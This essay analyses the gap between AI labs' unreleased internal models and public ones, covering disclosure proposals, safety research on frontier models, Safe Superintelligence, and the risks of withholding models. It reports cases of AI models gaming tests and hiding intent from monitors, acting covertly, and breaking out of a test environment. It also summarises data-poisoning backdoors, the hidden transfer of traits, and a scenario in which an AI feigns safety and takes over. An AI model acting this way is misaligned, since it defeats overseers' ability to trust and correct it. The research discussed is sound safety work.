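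The formula also assumes that progress is smooth, but it comes in jumps. Epoch AI has found that since January 2026 the best models with downloadable weights have been on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones, far more than the 4.7 points that the formula gives. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 helps explain the difference. It scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier with 153.5, nearly two points more. The best closed score had risen another six points by the time OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, three days after Kimi K2.6. Of the roughly eight points between Kimi K2.6 and the best closed model, six came from those five months of progress and the other two from the size of the jump that Gemini 3 Pro made.

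An internal model can make the same kind of jump, so averages over many models are safer than an estimate for one.

The formula works well for o3. When OpenAI published o3's results in December 2024, the best model it sold was o1, with about 143 points. The version of o3 it released the following April scores 147.3, about 4 points higher. At the usual pace, the 3.8-month delay would produce a gap of 4.5 points. But one case is a weak test, and the scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for GPT-5.5, 155.4 to 165.8, is wider than the gap a four-month delay would produce. If the same errors affect all models, comparisons between models will be more reliable than that range suggests.

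Most internal models have no public score. For example, Epoch AI includes Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician in its list and marks it as unreleased, but gives no score for it.

### Results from models nobody else can use

Sometimes a company publishes something that an internal model has done. This is the most direct evidence outsiders get, because it doesn't depend on guessing when training ended. OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 mathematics olympiad was an early example, and the results since then have been much more impressive:

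- In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on encryption methods that Mythos had found. One broke new ground against HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, and the other improved on earlier attacks against a weakened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data.
- In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years, using an unreleased research version of Claude.
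- On December 2 Anthropic published a counterexample that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space (roughly, every well-behaved transformation of a space with infinitely many dimensions) maps some smaller closed part of the space into itself, apart from the trivial part containing only zero. An internal Claude model built an operator that doesn't.

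Readers don't have to trust Anthropic about the counterexample, because the proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how the site rebuilt the proof from scratch, ran it through three independent checking programs and confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem. Anthropic therefore had a model that could produce such a counterexample by December 2.

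It is harder to say whether the public models could have done it too. To show a lead, someone would have to give a public model the same problem, with as much computing power and expert help, and see it fail. A success may reflect the company's larger computing budget as well as the model. Companies also choose which results to publish, and may never mention the problems their models failed to solve.

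An impressive discovery by an unreleased model may not be proof of an unusual ability. MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026) reports that the model found a flaw in firmware that most servers run on in November 2026, but that Google had found the same flaw.

An internal model's lead may be limited to one subject, as OpenAI's may have been to mathematics in 2025. Mathematics is an especially favourable subject because a program can check the answers. Internal models can also be unpolished, slow or expensive, so a company's engineers may prefer the public one for everyday work.

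Astra's release let outsiders compare its early results with the finished model. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers had used it to help solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The released model was also better at a wide range of other tasks, though by varying margins. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6%, against 65.7% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and took about half the time. That is a solid improvement, but smaller than the mathematics results might have suggested.

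Anthropic's results are stronger evidence of a general lead when taken together, because they cover number theory, analysis, cryptography and firmware. But they don't all come from one model, and all of these tasks reward long chains of technical reasoning. They provide almost no evidence about whether the internal models are also better at tasks such as managing a project or judging which experiment is worth running.

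### Whether the gap will last

Much of the concern about unreleased models depends on what companies will do once AI can carry out AI research. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Of the 20 with a clear view, 10 expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things like government intervention or company culture.

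On a looser question, a larger majority (17 of the 25) expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. Participants generally used "internal" to mean withheld from the public, but not necessarily from government agencies.

One start-up founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because companies want to beat each other and have to show investors growing revenue. "Holding a model back is expensive," the founder said. Seven participants said the government might step in, and one expected that "the FBI would raid them".

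The participants were probably not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and those who worry about secret AI research may have been more eager to discuss it. Field's team also used Claude to sort the answers into categories.

Events since then have supported both camps. Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public, as the larger group would have predicted. But OpenAI began selling GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 despite rating it High for self-improvement, its category for AI that could speed up AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on the company's own use of the model, so a company can sell a model and still use it for research. The US government did intervene in June 2026, but its export controls removed a model from public use rather than forcing a company to release one.

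The companies haven't settled whether to keep releasing frontier models, and Mills's sources described a debate about reserving them for internal use. One proposal is to sell products that use the strongest models for work in science or business without giving customers the models. That would make the gap harder to measure, because people could see what the product did but not test the model behind it. Shlegeris notes that companies already have a reason to do this, since finished applications earn higher margins than access to a model.

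### What developers could disclose

Outsiders would not have to guess how far internal models are ahead of public ones if developers regularly published a few facts. Charnock and colleagues propose that each developer disclose what its internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards it applies, and who may use the models and for what purposes.

Their proposals on capabilities would measure the gap most directly. A developer would report how its internal models score on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as SWE-Bench Pro for programming and RE-Bench for research engineering, and describe any sudden advance over its public models in areas like hacking. It would do this after every major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner. It would also report what share of the computing power it uses to run models for its own staff goes to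 internal models instead of public ones. A rise in that share would suggest that the internal models had become much more useful than the public ones, even if nobody outside the developer knew their scores.

The proposals on use would help outsiders judge what the gap means. They cover how long the models work without human direction, from seconds to days, and what proportion of the changes to the company's training systems a human expert reviews. An internal model 5 points ahead of public ones is less worrying if it only answers questions than if it spends days rewriting the code for its successor.

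Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that benchmark scores will become less informative as models approach the maximum. A company whose internal and public models both score 98% could truthfully report almost no difference between them, even if the internal model were more capable.

A more basic objection is that a rule meant to make secret models safer could speed up the race. Evidence that an internal model is far ahead shows that such a model is possible, and competitors may hurry to match it. They might also learn of a new training run long before the release, or copy a shift of computing power towards internal research.

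Charnock and colleagues answer that a developer can publish summaries instead of exact figures, delay some details, and give the most sensitive ones only to regulators or to auditors who have signed confidentiality agreements. Each option has a drawback. A report published three months late misses 3.5 points of progress at the usual pace and 7 points at double that pace. A private report helps a regulator but no one else. A summary doesn't protect the size of the gap, because even "our internal model is 10 points ahead" contains the information that would alarm a competitor.

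The objection is weaker where competitors have already heard the news through gossip, because the public then learns much more from a disclosure than competitors do. It also applies much less to safeguards and rules for staff, since a rival gains little from learning how often people review an AI's code or how many employees have access to the model.

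## Building frontier models for safety research and not releasing them

A gap between internal and public models might be acceptable if companies used the internal ones mainly to learn how to make AI safe. Anthropic started out with a version of this idea. The argument has three premises:

- Some dangers appear only in the strongest models, and some safety methods work only on them.
- Researchers who have no such model of their own cannot study these things well enough.
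- A model that never leaves the company adds little to the race between developers.

If all three are true, a careful lab may train the best model in the world, as long as it studies the model and does not release it.

*Core views on AI safety*, a 2023 essay by Anthropic, was the first full statement of the case for frontier safety research. It gave four reasons for working on large models. First, the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level. Second, some safety methods seemed to work only on large models. Examples were Constitutional AI, in which a model corrects its own answers against a list of written principles, and debate, in which models argue with each other in front of a judge. Third, researchers had to see how safety methods change as models grow. Fourth, if large models turned out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models could prove it.

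These are reasons to study the strongest models, but they don't show that doing so is harmless. Anthropic called this a difficult trade-off. It did not want safety research to speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but it thought a cautious lab working far behind the frontier would make much slower progress on research it considered vital. It also wanted an organisation that could quickly build new safety methods into real systems. That is a reason to have products, so even in 2023 the company was not arguing for a research-only lab.

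When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it used the argument as part of its case against pausing alone, writing that responsible developers "would lose their ability to do safety research". It added that this had not happened yet. A board member wrote that the new policy avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor.

The need for frontier models was used in 2023 to justify building them, and in 2026 to justify not promising to stop. The 2026 argument doesn't depend on keeping any model private. It also has no obvious limit, because any company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can use it however dangerous the models are.

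Matuschak's *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the 2023 essay, raises an objection that applies to both versions. Founders, funders and employees all have enormous incentives to accelerate, so a claim that they will resist needs a long justification. The essay doesn't give one, and it doesn't discuss how other labs will react to what Anthropic does.

### Which findings needed a frontier model

Safety research from 2025 and 2026 gives mixed support to the claim that researchers need the strongest models.

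OpenAI ran an experiment that outsiders could not have done on the same model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes training a reasoning model comparable to o3-mini on programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, for example by making a program quit before it could fail a test, and it often wrote down its plan first. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught far more of the cheating when it could read this reasoning than when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalised the reasoning model for revealing an intention to cheat in its reasoning, it learned to hide the intention and kept cheating.

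OpenAI didn't show customers this reasoning in full, and only OpenAI could change how the model was trained. But the experiment required control over training more than it required a state-of-the-art model. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 reasoning model, so outsiders could have tried a similar experiment on it.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 depended more on the strength of the models. *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (余, 2026), a Chinese news article, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model found a flaw in the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. A much weaker model would probably have missed the flaw, and OpenAI would still have believed the environment was secure. This is good evidence that some dangers appear only in strong models. It is also an awkward example for anyone who wants to study such models in private, because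 OpenAI learned of the danger by accidentally attacking another company.

Other findings require a strong model, but it can be one that has already been released. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6 Astra, which had then been on sale for two months, underperforms on safety research tasks. This matters if labs plan to let AI do much of their safety work, and nobody could have learned it about Astra from a smaller model.

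Researchers have made several important discoveries with much weaker models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, on data that included documents designed to make a model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

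In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers became fonder of owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family, and the effect also appeared in a small open-weight model. A company that distils a secret model into a product could therefore pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading the training data.

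Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, fairly directly tested Anthropic's claim that Constitutional AI required a large model. Anthropic developed the method in 2022 on a model with 52 billion weights, and Zhang tried it on an open-weight model with 8 billion. The smaller model became harder to provoke into harmful answers, but it also became less helpful and showed signs of collapse, the deterioration that can happen when a model learns from its own output. So a small model can now do part of what the method was meant to achieve, but it does it badly.

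Smaller models are also safer than frontier models for research that deliberately produces dangerous behaviour. In 2023, Anthropic said it planned to study deception by training it into small models, because bringing out dangerous abilities in a large model "carries obvious risks". It said it did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

Experiments on small models cannot show whether a result holds for much larger ones. The poisoning study covered a wide range of sizes, but its largest model was tiny by 2026 standards. Someone with access to a frontier model would have to check whether the result holds at that scale.

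The evidence supports a weaker premise than the one in the argument. A frontier model lets researchers discover some dangers earlier, but weaker and cheaper models usually catch up. Researchers who need weights they can modify wait roughly five to eight months, because recent frontier models stayed internal for one to four months and open-weight models lag by another four. That delay is short for most scientific work but long if a company is using the dangerous model every day in the meantime.

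Outside researchers can sometimes do this work without owning a model, if a developer cooperates. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models not to act covertly, for example by hiding a mistake or secretly breaking a rule. Covert actions by o3 fell from 13% of cases to 0.4%. But the models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement. OpenAI was already selling both models. Apollo needed OpenAI to train them differently and let outsiders examine the results, which a developer can do without anyone building a new frontier model.

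### Whether a research model stays out of the race

A withheld model can still affect the race through rumours, theft, departing staff, distillation and use in AI research. A lab that was serious about building a model only for safety research could rule out the last two by forbidding anyone to distil the model or use it to build a more capable successor.

The rule would be hard to apply, because safety research and capabilities research overlap. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic classed much of its work as "alignment capabilities", meaning new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. It noted that people in AI safety often argue about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also made models much more profitable, was "really" safety research, and Anthropic thinks it was. If so, a lab could use an unreleased model purely for safety research and still discover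 another technique that improves everyone's products.

A lab can't fully keep a model secret while using it to warn the world, because convincing evidence that a model is dangerous is usually also evidence that it is capable. One of Anthropic's reasons for working with large models was to obtain proof if they turned out to be very dangerous. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that if alignment proved nearly impossible, he would want "very strong evidence" to take to government officials, because a warning without it would not be credible. But a lab that shows officials a model that can outwit its testers also reveals to them, and perhaps eventually to its competitors, that such a model can be built.

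A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a less careful rival will build a dangerous model in h months, and a careful lab can build one now. If this has no effect on the rival, the careful lab gets h months to study the danger first. If it speeds up the rival by a months, the lab gets only h − a months, and everyone else also loses a months in which to prepare, for example by passing laws or doing safety research on weaker models. Let v be the extra value of a month spent studying the dangerous model directly, and w the value of a lost month of other preparation. Building the model is worthwhile if:

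(h − a) × v > a × w

If a month of direct study is worth as much as a month of other preparation, building the model helps only if it speeds up the rival by less than half the head start. With a six-month head start, the limit is therefore three months. Speeding up the rival by two months would give four months of direct study at the loss of two months of other preparation, so building the model would help, but it would not if the rival sped up by four months. If direct study is worth three times as much as other preparation, the limit rises to four and a half months.

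Rethink Priorities' best guess is that GPT-3 caused a speed-up of six months, which would eliminate the head start in this example. But OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3, so a withheld model should cause a much smaller speed-up if the lab can keep its methods secret.

The calculation also assumes that the careful lab uses its head start for safety research. A lab with a large lead over its rivals has good commercial reasons to use some of that time for other things.

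### Who pays for a model that nobody can buy

A lab that keeps its best model for research has to pay for it without selling it. In 2024 Amodei said that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train, and that he expected frontier models that year to cost about $1 billion each. Perrigo estimated that, if the trend continued, models in the generation after that would cost about $10 billion each.

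Anthropic's history shows how these costs change a company. In 2022 it had about 50 employees and kept its first Claude for research. By 2024 it had about 500, had raised more than $7 billion and was selling its best model to the public. Perrigo listed several ways it might pay for its next models. Big technology companies might invest more, perhaps in return for changes to the structure that lets Anthropic's board weigh its mission against profit. The government might fund it, or a larger competitor might buy it. Anthropic could also sell Claude more aggressively, which would expose it to more market pressure.

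The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to more than $11.5 billion in the same quarter of 2026. But Anthropic made a net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025, five times its loss in 2024. A net loss can include accounting charges as well as spending, so this figure is not what its models cost to build. The newspaper did, however, describe Anthropic and its rivals as struggling with the very high cost of building more advanced systems.

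The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* put the company's projected operating profit for that quarter at $559 million, a margin of about 5%. If withholding its best model reduced Anthropic's sales by a tenth, it would lose about $1.15 billion in revenue. With costs unchanged, the profit would become a loss of nearly $600 million. Some costs would fall because the company would have fewer customers to serve, but it would still have to pay for the training. A company in this position can hold back a model for a few months, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, much more easily than it can permanently.

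Shareholders add to the pressure. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentioned that Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public on November 19, 2026. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board may legally sacrifice some profit for its mission. A separate trust with no financial stake in the company can appoint some of the directors. These arrangements allow Anthropic to hold back a model, but they don't replace the revenue it would lose by doing so.

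Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was that a safer technology would make more money. If that is true, selling models and studying their dangers go well together. But the bet offers no way to pay for a model that a company has decided is too dangerous to sell, and the argument for private safety research matters most for such models.

### Safe Superintelligence

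Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, tried to avoid the problem by founding a company that would sell nothing before it had built safe superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) launched in June 2024 (Hetzner, 2024). Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Levy, a former colleague at OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple.

On its website, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) called itself the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product". It claimed that its business model protected safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure. It planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. SSI therefore accepts that a safety-minded company should build extremely powerful models, but it plans to release one at the end rather than hold them back for study indefinitely.

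Sutskever sounded less certain when Patel interviewed him in November 2025. Asked whether the plan was still a straight shot, he answered "Maybe". He still liked the idea of escaping the "rat race" of the market, but said SSI might change course because superintelligence might take a long time to build and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

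His second reason counts directly against keeping models private. He said that seeing an AI do something makes a much stronger impression than reading an essay about future AI, which is easy to forget. Over the previous year, he had come to think that companies should deploy AI step by step and in advance, because even most people who work on it cannot imagine what is coming. Even with a straight shot, he expected to release the final system gradually.

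Patel also argued that aircraft and the Linux operating system became much safer more because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them than because designers thought hard about safety beforehand. A lab that never releases a model sees only the failures that its own staff run into. Learning from public use works well for ordinary faults but less well for dangers like the theft of weights or the design of a weapon, where the first failure in public might be a disaster. The argument is therefore a good reason to release moderately risky models, but not the most dangerous ones.

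Sutskever did not say how SSI would make money, only that it was concentrating on research and that the answer "will reveal itself". SSI had raised $3 billion by then, far less than its competitors, but he argued that it could manage with less because they use much of their computing power to serve customers and have many staff working on sales and product features. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that OpenAI had to divide this among many projects. He also thought that proving a new idea did not require the largest computers, though he accepted that more computing power helps in building the very best system.

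SSI did eventually need the larger computers, and in July 2026 it announced a substantial investment from the chipmaker Nvidia that would multiply its computing power tenfold within 12 months. The company said its research had reached the point of being "worth scaling", according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. 余 puts the investment at $5 billion and reports that Nvidia had received rare access to SSI's highly confidential research. SSI therefore showed work that customers had never seen to an investor that sells chips to most of its competitors. For a company without products to show investors, sharing secret research is the obvious way to persuade them.

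In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a launch might be close, but none followed. According to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?*, a forecast updated that autumn, SSI had raised about $8 billion and had roughly 50 employees, but had released no model, product or paper in more than two years. FutureSearch estimated an 8% chance that SSI would release or announce anything in 2026, and a 42% chance that it would still have shown nothing by the end of 2028.

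SSI has shown that a famous scientist can raise billions of dollars for research without selling anything, but nobody outside the company knows how good its models are, so it's unclear whether this is enough to stay at the frontier. Anthropic took in more from customers in the second quarter of 2026 than SSI has ever raised. FutureSearch expects SSI to reach a frontier-class model only in about April 2031. Sutskever thinks that making today's language models larger brings diminishing returns, so a better idea might make up for the difference in money. If it doesn't, lack of money may be the main reason SSI doesn't advance the existing frontier.

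### Cheaper ways to study strong models

A lab that wants to do safety research has several options short of training the world's best model and hiding it.

It can study models that other companies have released. This costs little, advances neither frontier, and is enough for many behavioral tests. But researchers have to wait for the release, and they can't see inside a closed model or change how its developer trains it. The developer's safeguards may also block the subjects they most want to test. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, keep ordinary customers from learning much about its hacking abilities. Researchers can look inside open-weight models and change them, but these models are about four months behind closed ones and lack some of the strongest abilities.

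A developer can also agree to give outsiders early access, which would remove most of the delay. The Apollo study shows that this access can extend to how a model is trained. Competitors can make such agreements too. Sutskever described cooperation between OpenAI and Anthropic on safety as a small first step, and predicted more of it as AI becomes more powerful. In November 2026, Mowshowitz wrote about OpenAI's new "somewhat embedded evaluators".

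Outsiders give up independence in exchange for access to a developer's models. The developer chooses who gets access, what they may see and often what they may publish. METR's team at Anthropic, for example, was tiny compared with the company's own and could not publish much of its best evidence. The arrangement also works only while developers want it. It would be a poor safeguard against a company that had decided to hide a dangerous model, and outsiders would have no model of their own if the developer ended the agreement.

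A lab that wants full control over a model and its training can train its own just behind the frontier. It can look inside the model, change the training and run any experiment it likes without setting a new capability record. Waiting also saves money, because if training methods keep improving at their past rate, a lab that stays eight months behind needs about half as much computing power as the leader did. But the lab may not know where the frontier is, because it cannot see its rivals' unreleased models. If it needs revenue, it will also have to compete with a weaker product.

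Above all, a lab that stays behind the frontier gives up early warning. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in February 2026. A lab eight months behind would have had a comparable model to study in October, four months after the public could first use Fable 5.

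## Whether withholding a finished model lowers the risk

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that a company may do more harm than good by keeping the world's best model from the public until it is safe. The post appeared in June 2026 on the secondary blog of the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts how AI will develop. Reletter's newsletter directory page, *AI Futures Research Notes*, lists Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo as the blog's authors. The post is in the first person singular, so one of them probably wrote it.

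### Why the decisive step may come before release

The post describes an AI takeover as a two-step cycle. A lab first uses an AI internally for research, and the AI helps build a stronger successor. The lab then releases the successor. If the successor has the goal of taking over and is able to, it does. Otherwise, the lab uses it for research and the cycle repeats.

A safety test at release may come too late, even if the disaster would happen after release. A model gets its goals from its training, and an unreleased predecessor may have chosen the data, written the code and graded the results. If the predecessor had unintended goals, or served a few people inside the company, its successor may too. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and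 government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills humanity in 2030, years after people could have prevented it.

The post argues that a company hoping never to release a superhuman AI would probably fail, because the AI could pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people who wanted to contain it, or escape. Competitors and governments would also press for its release because it would be so useful.

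Delaying release also has drawbacks for everyone else. People can't prepare for abilities they haven't seen, the few who control the best model gain power over the rest, and outside researchers have only weaker models to study and work with. The post therefore recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal use. Pausing everything for four months doesn't widen the gap between a company's internal and public models, but delaying only the release gives its staff four more months of progress that the public can't see.

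The argument applies better to future models than to Mythos. By Anthropic's own figures, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI development work in August 2026 and did none of it fully autonomously, so people could still catch a bad choice of training data. The post describes the risk of a global catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low, and its author is far from confident about the policy conclusions.

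In July the AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The philosopher Nick Bostrom would instead put the delay after training. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and finds that under many assumptions it is best to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully (Bostrom, 2026). If the company used the model to build successors during that pause, it would run into the problem that the post describes.

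### Releasing a model before using it for research

In a footnote, the post makes the more radical proposal that once models can automate AI research, or nearly can, companies should release each one publicly *before* using it for their own research.

With Mythos Preview, this would have kept Anthropic's researchers from using the model for about 15 weeks, until the release of Fable 5. In the earlier hypothetical example, a lab that spent four months using the best public model instead of its own secret one would lose about three weeks of progress. A company with a comfortable lead could accept that loss once, but it would lose time again with every model, and competitors could start using each model on the same day as its own staff.

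The rule is also hard to define. Companies use early snapshots of a model to help finish training it, as OpenAI did with Codex, so the rule would require them to stop doing this or release the snapshots. They also have to test whether a model can automate AI research by having it try some. The rule would have to permit the test but forbid staff to use what the model produces.

It also does not specify how long "before" is. A company could release a model in the morning and start using it that afternoon, which would give outsiders little time to find problems. Waiting a month would be more useful but also more expensive.

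The post suggests limiting the harm of release by blocking customers from using a model for frontier AI research, which Anthropic has begun trying to do. This creates a bigger loophole. A company that sells a blocked version and gives its staff an unblocked one has obeyed the rule, but the public still can't use the model for AI research, though they can at least see how capable it is at everything else.

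The rule is hardest to follow when a model is both good at AI research and too dangerous to sell, because the company would then have to leave it idle. The post accepts this, and adds that such a model might be too dangerous to train at all, since someone could steal it or the model could persuade people to deploy it. The proposal therefore becomes a limit on training for the most dangerous models.

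For other models, a company could follow a rule like this if it set a minimum wait and let auditors see how it used them internally. OpenAI has shown that a company will sell a model it rates High for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI called Astra a competitive advantage while customers were still waiting for it, and under such a rule it would have to give up that advantage.

### Kokotajlo's argument against secrecy

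Kokotajlo had made a broader case against secret models in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means an AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months usually passed between developing a new capability and announcing it. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to try to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals or a government shutdown.

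Only a few dozen people would then check whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Before the first atomic test, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations and concluded that it was safe. Kokotajlo expects equally important arguments inside an AGI project, based less on calculation and more on speculation.

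More researchers would help most with failures that the AI tries to hide. Suppose each research team has a 5% chance of noticing such a failure, independently of the others. The chance that at least one team notices is then 14% with three teams (1 − 0.95³) and 92% with fifty. Real teams use similar methods and miss similar things, so the gain would be smaller, but it could still be large. Even if the AI is perfectly obedient, secrecy leaves a tiny group with unprecedented power, which Kokotajlo thinks would tempt even well-meaning people.

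Kokotajlo used to believe that openness was harmful because it would set off a race, but came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway. The Manhattan Project kept its work secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Kokotajlo now wants companies to:

- publish the scores of their best internal models once these pass agreed benchmarks
- publish a safety case, which is a written argument that their systems are safe, and let employees criticise it in public
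- give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model the company still uses internally

The weights would stay secret under this plan.

Critics reply that American companies don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so rivals would learn a lot from such openness. Published results would point rivals to promising research directions and help them raise money, and access to the model would let them distil it. The policy might also hurt the companies that care most about safety, if they also tend to guard their secrets best.

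The record since 2022 suggests the critics are right that rivals can speed up when they hear of a competitor's progress. OpenAI apparently hurried ChatGPT out after hearing about Claude, and competing reasoning models appeared only after o1 was on sale. But Kokotajlo's defenders argue that people in the industry and their investors mostly know what is happening already, while the public can dismiss a rumour as hype, so the public would learn more from official figures than rivals would. And helping rivals catch up makes the world less safe only if the leader would have spent the extra time on safety.

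### What withholding protects against

Anthropic defended its handling of Mythos Preview mainly as a way to give cyber defenders a head start. Finding and exploiting serious software flaws used to take rare expertise, and the model made it much cheaper. For example, it found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic expected other models, including some from less careful developers, to gain similar abilities soon.

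If everyone gets such a model on the same day, attackers have some natural advantages. They need only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all and get people to install the updates. An attacker can also run an AI agent on someone else's network without worrying about what it breaks, but a defender such as a hospital can't do that on its own network. In September, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

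Biology may favour attackers even more, because a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, while a software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day. But *Beware delaying public deployment* points out that a model can refuse dangerous questions about biology without hurting defenders much, whereas security staff need the same information as hackers. A developer whose refusals work may therefore have less reason to withhold a model over biological risks than over hacking. If users can easily get around the refusals, withholding is much more valuable.

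Withholding also stops rivals from speeding up their own work by distilling the model or using it in their research. The post calls this acceleration plausibly the biggest downside of release. It means somebody builds a dangerous model sooner, and it shrinks the lead that a careful company might use to slow down. Suppose a rival is eight months behind the leader but would be only four months behind if it could train on the leader's outputs. After a release, the leader could no longer spend a planned six months on safety tests without losing first place.

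A developer can make distillation harder without withholding the model, for example by hiding its reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. But a student model can also learn from final answers, and a company can't easily tell a rival's questions from a customer's.

The post accepts that the best policy against misuse might be to hold models back so long that public releases never push the frontier and defenders always have something better. Gwern attributed a similar policy to Anthropic in 2022. Holding models back this long would be expensive and take great discipline. If a company or a thief released a withheld model, the public would face several generations of progress at once.

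### Whether the defenders' head start worked

The 2026 evidence on cybersecurity is fairly encouraging for large companies but much less so for volunteers. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 large American organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not use it. Relative to the Chinese firms, the American organisations more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

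Attackers don't seem to have benefited from the extra disclosures. Before the programme, attackers were known to exploit 1.4% of these organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to 26 other large firms outside China. The share can fall even when the number doesn't. If a company discloses 2,000 flaws instead of 1,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the share halves from 1.4% to 0.7%. The model seems mostly to have found flaws that attackers weren't using yet, so the main benefit would come later, when attackers have similar models and those flaws are gone.

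Mosk calls the fall in exploitation suggestive because the study includes only 13 organisations with access, so its estimates may look more precise than they are. Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison because they disclose flaws under different rules, and the study can't show whether users installed the fixes.

Independent researchers who are paid to find software flaws did not have the model. Those who had worked only on software from companies with access reported 57% fewer flaws in that software, and about two and a half times as many in software from other vendors outside China. Some of the benefit therefore spread to companies without access.

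Open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, benefited less. Anthropic (2026) says that by November 2 its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in such software. The company had reported 5,087 of them to maintainers, who had fixed 629, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes and found that attackers had used just two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. *Glasswing* (2026), by the German site KIberblick, checked both sets of figures. It explains that 217 is the number marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to a report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on such flaws.

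By both counts, most reported flaws remain unfixed. Many reports were recent, so the proportion fixed should rise, but people need time to check them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, spent hours on five flaws that the model had labeled as confirmed and found that only one was real, with low severity. Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck is people's capacity to check, report and fix flaws. A longer head start would help these projects only if they also got more staff or better tools.

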